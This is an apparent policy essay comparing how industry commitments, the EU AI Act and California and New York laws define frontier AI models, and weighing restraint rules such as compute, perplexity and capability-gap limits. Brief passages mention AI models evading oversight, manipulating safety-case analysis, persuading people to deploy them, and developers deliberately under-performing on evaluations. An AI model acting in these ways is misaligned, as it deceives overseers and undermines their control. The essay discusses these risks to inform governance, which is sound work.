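In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They defined frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The word "existing" suggests a comparison with the strongest model anywhere, released or not. Read strictly, the definition covers no finished model, since a finished model already exists and can't exceed itself. Even if each model is compared only with the others, only one can qualify at a time on a single scale of capability. The founders evidently meant a broader group, since all four considered themselves frontier developers.

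The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed around the Seoul summit in May 2024, cover models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of "the most advanced models". Models from several developers can meet this definition at once. The signatories didn't specify whether an unreleased model can be among the most advanced. If one company secretly has a model far stronger than all others, and it counts as the most advanced, then the best public models, though no safer than before, no longer match it and fall outside the definition.

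The signatories promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life and not to "develop or deploy" it if they couldn't keep those risks below certain thresholds. This is one of the few shared commitments that cover training, internal development and release together. The phrase "most advanced models" identifies which models need attention, but the thresholds each company sets for itself determine when it must stop.

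### European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has these capabilities. The stricter duties have applied since August 2025.

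The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model favours comparison with released models. It excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, so an unreleased model used this way can't be among "the most advanced general-purpose AI models" that set the standard. The word "recorded" also suggests capabilities that someone has measured and reported.

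Most duties under the EU's AI Act begin when a developer places a model on the market. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before that point. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, also excludes a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable how far this exempts the leading companies' internal models. A model that writes most of the code behind a product on sale in Europe might count as essential to providing it, but a model used only for experiments probably would not.

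Two parts of the law cover the period before release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold, which it may know before training ends. Once the stricter duties apply, the developer must also assess risks from the model's development, as well as from its sale and use. However, it is doubtful whether those duties ever apply to a model that never goes on the market.

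The EU's Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Published in July 2025, it is a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they place it on the market. The report describes how they have used the model to develop or evaluate other models. Regulators can therefore learn about internal use, but usually only after it has gone on for months.

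The code also lets a developer do less new testing for a model that is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. The reference model must generally have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the code's full risk process, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. A rival's secret model would fail both requirements.

### California and New York

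California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Because this threshold doesn't depend on other models, a model above it remains a frontier model in law even after better ones appear. An unreleased model counts as soon as its training passes the threshold.

A fixed compute threshold is easy to apply but follows capability only loosely. If training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, as the estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggest, the largest training runs take about a year and a half to grow from the European threshold to the Californian one, which is ten times higher. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, developers will be able to match a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today with only 10²⁵ in about two years. A developer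 that distils a stronger model may get below the threshold sooner.

SB 53 distinguishes internal use from deployment, which means making a model available to a third party unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Limited access therefore generally counts as deployment. This would appear to include the access Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners to Mythos Preview, even though the public couldn't use the model.

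The law's main duties for internal models fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. They must review their safeguards before they deploy a model or use it extensively internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't get these summaries. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

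California's definition of catastrophic risk also contains a baseline. It excludes danger from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. As in the first Responsible Scaling Policy, rivals' models don't count toward the baseline, so a developer can't excuse dangerous output by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

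SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them decide what to put in them. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for complying with such laws, and its Responsible Scaling Policy explains that laws may define terms such as catastrophic risk differently. Calvin objects that this separate framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that a company can write one document for the law and another "for real". If they are right, California can enforce only the weaker document, and enforcement of the competitor clauses depends on Anthropic's own governance.

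New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have written into law a restraint condition with an absolute standard, forbidding a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version the governor agreed to in December instead follows California's approach, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and duties to publish and report, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

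Neither state limits how strong a model a company may train or use. According to Mathur, Amodei wants companies to assess risks before training or internal deployment, and regulators to be able to block either. He also wants a federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas. Calvin had criticised an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic for overriding significant parts of state law, possibly including the states' rules on internal use.

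The table compares the main texts. In the last column, E stands for the strongest existing model and R for the strongest released one.

| Text | Act it governs | What it compares a model with | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on the first Claude, 2023 | Release | The "public state of the art" | R |
| Promise attributed to Anthropic, 2022 | Release | "The frontier", known only second-hand | Probably R |
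| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 2026 | Use in research on later models | "The frontier", undefined | Unclear, perhaps Anthropic's own best model |
| Anthropic's competitor clauses, 2026 | Development and deployment | Highly capable models that competitors have or soon will have | E, with a forecast |
| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, 2026 | None directly; it calls for stronger safeguards | The best models of 2023 | Fixed |
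| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Deployment at High, development too at Critical | Absolute levels, adjustable if a rival develops or releases a dangerous system | Fixed, with an exception based on E or R |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | External launch, and large-scale internal use for some dangers | Absolute levels | Fixed |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | None; it only defines the term | "The most advanced existing models" | E |
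| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Development and deployment | "The most advanced models", then each company's own thresholds | Unspecified, then fixed |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Mainly placing on the market | The most advanced general-purpose models, or 10²⁵ operations | Mostly R, or fixed |
| California's SB 53, in force 2026 | None forbidden; duties cover deployment and internal use | 10²⁶ operations | Fixed |
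| New York's RAISE Act, in force 2027 | None forbidden; duties to publish and report | 10²⁶ operations | Fixed |

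## Comparing the definitions a restraint condition could adopt

Anyone who writes a restraint condition has five main kinds of rule to choose from:

- The E rule: a developer may not go beyond the strongest model that any other developer has, whether or not the public can use it.
- The R rule: a developer may not go beyond the strongest model that the public can use.
- Separate rules: a developer must meet one condition before it trains a model, another before its staff use it, and another before it releases it.
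- A fixed threshold: a developer may not pass a set level of compute or capability, or must first produce a set standard of safety evidence, whatever others have built.
- A gap cap: a developer's staff may not use a model that is more than a set distance ahead of the best public one.

The E rule and the R rule also have to specify whether they restrict training, internal use or release.

### One planned model under all five rules

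Suppose developer A's internal model scores 161 on an index and its public model scores 157. Competitor B's internal model scores 166 and its public model scores 160. These scores are invented. A can now train a model that would score 164. The strongest existing model (E) is B's internal model, at 166, and the strongest released model (R) is B's public model, at 160.

Under the E rule, A may train the new model, use it and sell it. An R rule on training forbids A from building it. An R rule on release lets A build it and use it internally indefinitely.

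In practice A can't apply the E rule, because it doesn't know that B's unreleased model scores 166. It knows only that B sells a model at 160 and probably has a better one. A's own internal model is four points ahead of its public one. If A assumes the same of B, it puts B at 164, which barely allows A's new model. At an estimate of 163, the rule would forbid it. If A counts only the models it can test, its limit is 160, and the E rule becomes the R rule. If B announced its true score, A would know that it could proceed, so under the E rule a company that discloses a strong unreleased model allows every company behind it to catch up.

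This comparison assumes that the separate rules let A train a model up to five points above R. Under those rules, A's staff may use the model in AI research only after an outside reviewer accepts the safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for that use. A may release the model only with filters that limit its hacking and weapons capabilities to the level of existing public models. The comparison also assumes a fixed threshold of 162 and a gap cap of five points above R.

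| Rule | May A train the 164 model? | May A use it internally? | May A release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E rule (limit 166) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R rule on training (limit 160) | No | No | No |
| R rule on release (limit 160) | Yes | Yes, without limit | No |
| Separate rules | Yes, up to 165 | In AI research, only after review | With filters |
| Fixed threshold (162) | No | No | No |
| Gap cap (5 points above R) | Yes | Yes, it is 4 points ahead | Yes, but it need not |

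B's model at 166 is already past the fixed threshold, so whoever writes that rule has to decide what happens to existing models. If B may keep using its model while A has to stop at 162, the rule protects B's lead.

B also breaks the gap cap, since its internal model is six points ahead of the best public one. It must release a model that scores at least 161 or stop using the 166 model. But if A releases its 164 model, B's lead over the best public model falls to two points, and B complies without doing anything. A cap on each company's lead over its own public model would prevent this. A would then have to release a model that scores at least 159 before its staff could use the 164 model.

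### How small steps add up

If everyone obeyed the E rule strictly, A could catch up to 166, but then neither company could go further. Few developers would accept that, so a real rule would probably allow a small margin, as the word "meaningfully" does in the promise that critics attribute to Anthropic.

Suppose each developer may exceed the current frontier by one point, and two developers take turns, with one launch a month between them. From a frontier of 160, A launches a model at 161 in January and B launches one at 162 in February. By December the frontier is at 172. This 12-point rise is close to the recent trend of 14 to 15 points a year on Epoch's index, although neither developer ever exceeded the frontier by more than one point. A third developer that launched every two months would add six points, for a total of 18, which is faster than the trend.

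Measurement error can have the same effect even if the rule allows no margin. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with a confidence interval of 151.54 to 158.38, and GPT-5.2 at 152.03, with an interval of 148.95 to 156.95. With intervals seven or eight points wide, a developer could exceed the limit by two or three points and plausibly claim to have only matched it.

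A limit on speed avoids the problem. Amodei proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that he wants shared safety standards and a cap on how fast AI can advance without checks. If each developer's best model could improve by only five points a year, A and B in the alternating example would have to stop in May, at 165. Each would compare its new model with its own model from a year earlier, so neither would need to know what the other had. But a developer far behind would face the same limit as the leader, although its models add less danger.

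### A limit on compute

The easiest fixed threshold to define is a number of computing operations. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring official approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². They don't expect developers to learn how to align a superintelligence before someone builds one. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits everywhere, but people could go on using current AI.

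The ban starts far below the present frontier. Its limit on training computation is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

Governments could verify such a limit because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. Under the proposal, governments would find the existing chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect how owners use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

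An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses half of that, 16 chips would need about four years to reach the ban's threshold, so one hidden cluster of that size poses little threat to the ban. The same cluster would pass the approval threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks, so the approval requirement is much easier to evade.

Better algorithms weaken any limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, then in a little over four years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that takes 10²⁶ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances frontier AI or undermines verification. This restriction is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can work out a better training method without a data centre.

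They acknowledge that the agreement would also give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, could expose sensitive information to inspectors, and would create some openings for authoritarian control, though they think the present course creates more. They say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

### A limit on perplexity

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* would set the limit by capability. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity on held-out data from its own codebase, where lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

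This number is available throughout pretraining, unlike a benchmark score, so a developer can stop a run when the number reaches the limit, without forecasting the result. It also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on compute does not. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes under the name Tenobrus prefers it to compute for that reason.

But a model's perplexity score doesn't show what it will be able to do. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the scale. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki concedes that he doesn't know which abilities will come next and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit above 0.7 would at least stop developers before the range that worries him.

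The easiest way to evade a perplexity limit is to improve models after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built nearly everything it released up to GPT-5.2, including its first reasoning models. Pachocki wants the limits to rest on "other measurements" as well, and those measurements would have to provide much of the restraint.

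A series of limits raises a further difficulty. All text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. Mint's *Explained* reports the essay's claim that, near that floor, smaller gains in perplexity correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Equally spaced limits would therefore permit larger and larger jumps in what models can do.

Companies would also have to agree on how to measure it. Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Researchers at Google DeepMind add that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. An evaluator could give every developer the same secret test text and measure the error per character, so that differences in how their models split text into tokens wouldn't affect the scores. Developers would still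 differ in how closely their training data resembled the test.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki hasn't yet specified where the first limit should be or when it should begin. Pachocki's example of a milestone that would let developers go further is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But he leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

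### Safety evidence as the limit

A fixed threshold can also be a standard of proof for safety. In his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) argues that confidence in safety must constrain the scaling of AI. He wants governments to turn company policies into mandatory "safety bars for continued development", which auditors, public agencies or international bodies could enforce. In November he added that developers should agree on standards for attacking one another's safety cases before a model's first use.

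OpenAI has applied a version of this to itself. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. He thinks safety should take priority if OpenAI can't meet certain safety bars without slowing the growth of capabilities. He doesn't give the level at which Astra would have failed.

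The industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describe in more detail what such evidence should cover. Once a model can automate AI research, its developer should argue convincingly that not even a malicious insider with full access could use it to do much more catastrophic harm. The safeguards would have to bind the chief executive too. Outside bodies would decide whether the argument was good enough.

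A standard of proof becomes harder to meet when the evidence gets worse. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning out. A developer could therefore fail a test that it would have passed a year earlier, even if its new model were no more capable than the old one. A limit on compute or perplexity would stay the same as the evidence got worse.

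The weakness is that people have to judge the evidence, so two reviewers of a safety case are more likely to disagree than two inspectors counting chips. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It also warns that AI systems may by then do much of the analysis behind a safety case, and could manipulate it.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, explores how frontier developers could pause together when one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In the example, a dangerous result from B's 166 model could stop A from training its 164 model, before A had anything to test. This would work only if B had to report the result, and B would have a commercial reason to avoid looking for such results.

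### Release before use in research

Lifland suggests that companies release a model before they use it to automate AI research. This would be a separate rule for one kind of internal use, and it would keep the gap between internal and released models small where he considers it most dangerous. Company A could train its 164 model, but would have to release it before its staff could use it to develop a successor.

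An R rule on release forbids that sale because it would raise R from 160 to 164. A company bound by both rules could build the model but couldn't use it for research until another developer had released something as strong. Together, the rules would slow the feedback loop in AI research considerably, though neither was designed for that.

A company could comply with a loosely worded rule in form only. Fable 5's filters block some requests for help with frontier AI development, so Anthropic could release the filtered model while its own staff used the unfiltered one for research. Preventing this would require giving the public the research abilities too, which would help every competitor speed up. A rule about the order of release and use would also come too late for any model that is too dangerous even to train. A footnote to *Beware delaying public deployment* says some models might be,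 because someone could steal them or the models could persuade people to deploy them.

### Which risks each rule covers

An R rule on release covers misuse by outsiders and makes distillation harder. It does not address sabotage or theft inside company A, or A's use of the model to build the next one. An R rule on training covers all these risks, because the 164 model would never exist, but defenders would not have it either.

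The E rule restrains only whoever is ahead. It would keep B from going beyond 166 but would not block anything A is likely to attempt. It suits someone concerned mainly with how quickly the world's best AI improves, but does little for someone worried about what a particular company does with its models.

A cap on the gap between the strongest existing model and the strongest released one addresses concentrated power and an uninformed public, at the risk of more misuse. Fixed thresholds are better suited to misuse and accidents that depend on a model's general capability. However, they miss small specialised systems, such as biological design tools, and allow any gap between existing and released models below the threshold.

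Separate rules can match each risk to the act that creates it by requiring secure storage before training, monitoring before internal use and filters before release. Pachocki says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's AI, and separate rules can accommodate that need. A could let security teams use the 164 model to repair software while keeping it out of research on its successors. The two uses draw on many of the same coding skills, so someone would have to monitor what staff did with the model.

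### Verification and evasion

Outsiders can check an R rule on release without the developer's help, because anyone can test a public product, but checking an R rule on training or internal use requires access to the company. An evaluator inside A could check the gap cap using A's internal score and the public models, without anything from B.

Applying the E rule requires secret scores from every developer. An evaluator trusted by all of them could collect the scores and tell A only whether 164 was within its limit. A could still work out B's score exactly by asking about 164, 165, 166 and 167 in turn, so the evaluator would have to limit how many questions A could ask.

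Every rule based on test scores gives developers a reason to score badly. A model's result depends on the tools, instructions and computing time it gets, so A could test a model capable of scoring 164 under poor conditions and report 160. Outside testers can guard against this only if they can try to get the model's best performance themselves.

The choice of test also matters. Anthropic's Model 2, for example, has a much larger lead over Mythos 5 in research than in general ability. A company could comply with a five-point cap on the gap in general ability while its staff used a specialised model that was far ahead in AI research. A cap meant to limit the feedback loop would have to measure research ability directly.

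Developers can also move their work to models that a rule doesn't cover, as OpenAI's researchers apparently did when the company restricted Astra in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this happened at a company that wanted its restriction to work. The move doesn't necessarily mean the restriction failed, since its aim was to contain Astra rather than to slow research. But a rule meant to slow research would have to cover all models above some level, and developers could still move their work to models just below it.

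### If rivals ignore the rule

Suppose A adopts a rule and B doesn't, and B's internal and public models both improve by 15 points over the next year. The table shows the strongest model A could have in use under each rule.

| Rule | A's limit now | A's limit after a year |
|---|---|---|
| E rule | 166 | 181 |
| R rule on training | 160 | 175 |
| Separate rules, with training up to 5 points above R | 165 | 180 |
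| Fixed threshold | 162 | 162 |
| Gap cap of 5 points above R | 165 | 180 |

When the limit depends on B's models, it rises as they improve, so A gives up little and the rule does little to slow the industry. Under the fixed threshold, A ends the year 19 points behind B's best model, or about 15 months of progress at B's pace.

Many people object to unilateral restraint because, if a careful developer stops, the lead passes to less careful ones, and the careful one has less influence and less to offer defenders. Anthropic's safety policy rests partly on this argument. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts similarly say that no single company can credibly slow down on its own, so the companies want a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

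Even a whole country would gain little time by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to be global, since they think solving alignment could take decades.

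The objection is strongest when the developer that stops is much safer than the others. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18.5%. If one developer stops, that chance falls to 14.3%, and the risk from each of the others would have to rise to about 6.6% to cancel the gain. But if the developer that stops had a risk of only 1%, a rise from 5% to about 5.3% in each of the others would cancel the gain.

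Nobody has measured how much one company's restraint changes the risk from its rivals. The risk could rise if customers and researchers move to less careful companies, or if the careful company had been setting standards that others followed. It could fall if rivals depend on copying the careful company's models, because they would slow down too.

Some safeguards make sense whatever rivals do. Stanciuc reports that both Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Pachocki have said that no company should let its safety depend on its competitors. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed an outside company however careful other developers were. A rule requiring A to contain its models during tests would prevent that kind of harm even if B ignored it, and would be a much smaller sacrifice for A than a year at 162.

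The length of a pause also matters. OpenAI paused for about a week and a half in the autumn and still launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, within days of its rivals' new models. A leading company evidently doesn't lose its place through a short pause, but this is no evidence about a pause of a year. Pachocki promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. He presents these slowdowns as temporary, since he also thinks broader intervention is necessary.

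A developer can also make its restraint conditional by offering to stop at 162 if B does the same and both admit evaluators. The developer then avoids most of what it would lose by stopping alone, but most of these rules can't yet be verified. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now.

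Companies can help build that option without slowing down first. Competitors could see OpenAI's progress more clearly from its perplexity scores, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote on X that she hoped other companies would publish theirs, according to Mowshowitz. No other developer had agreed to the proposed limits when OpenAI published them.
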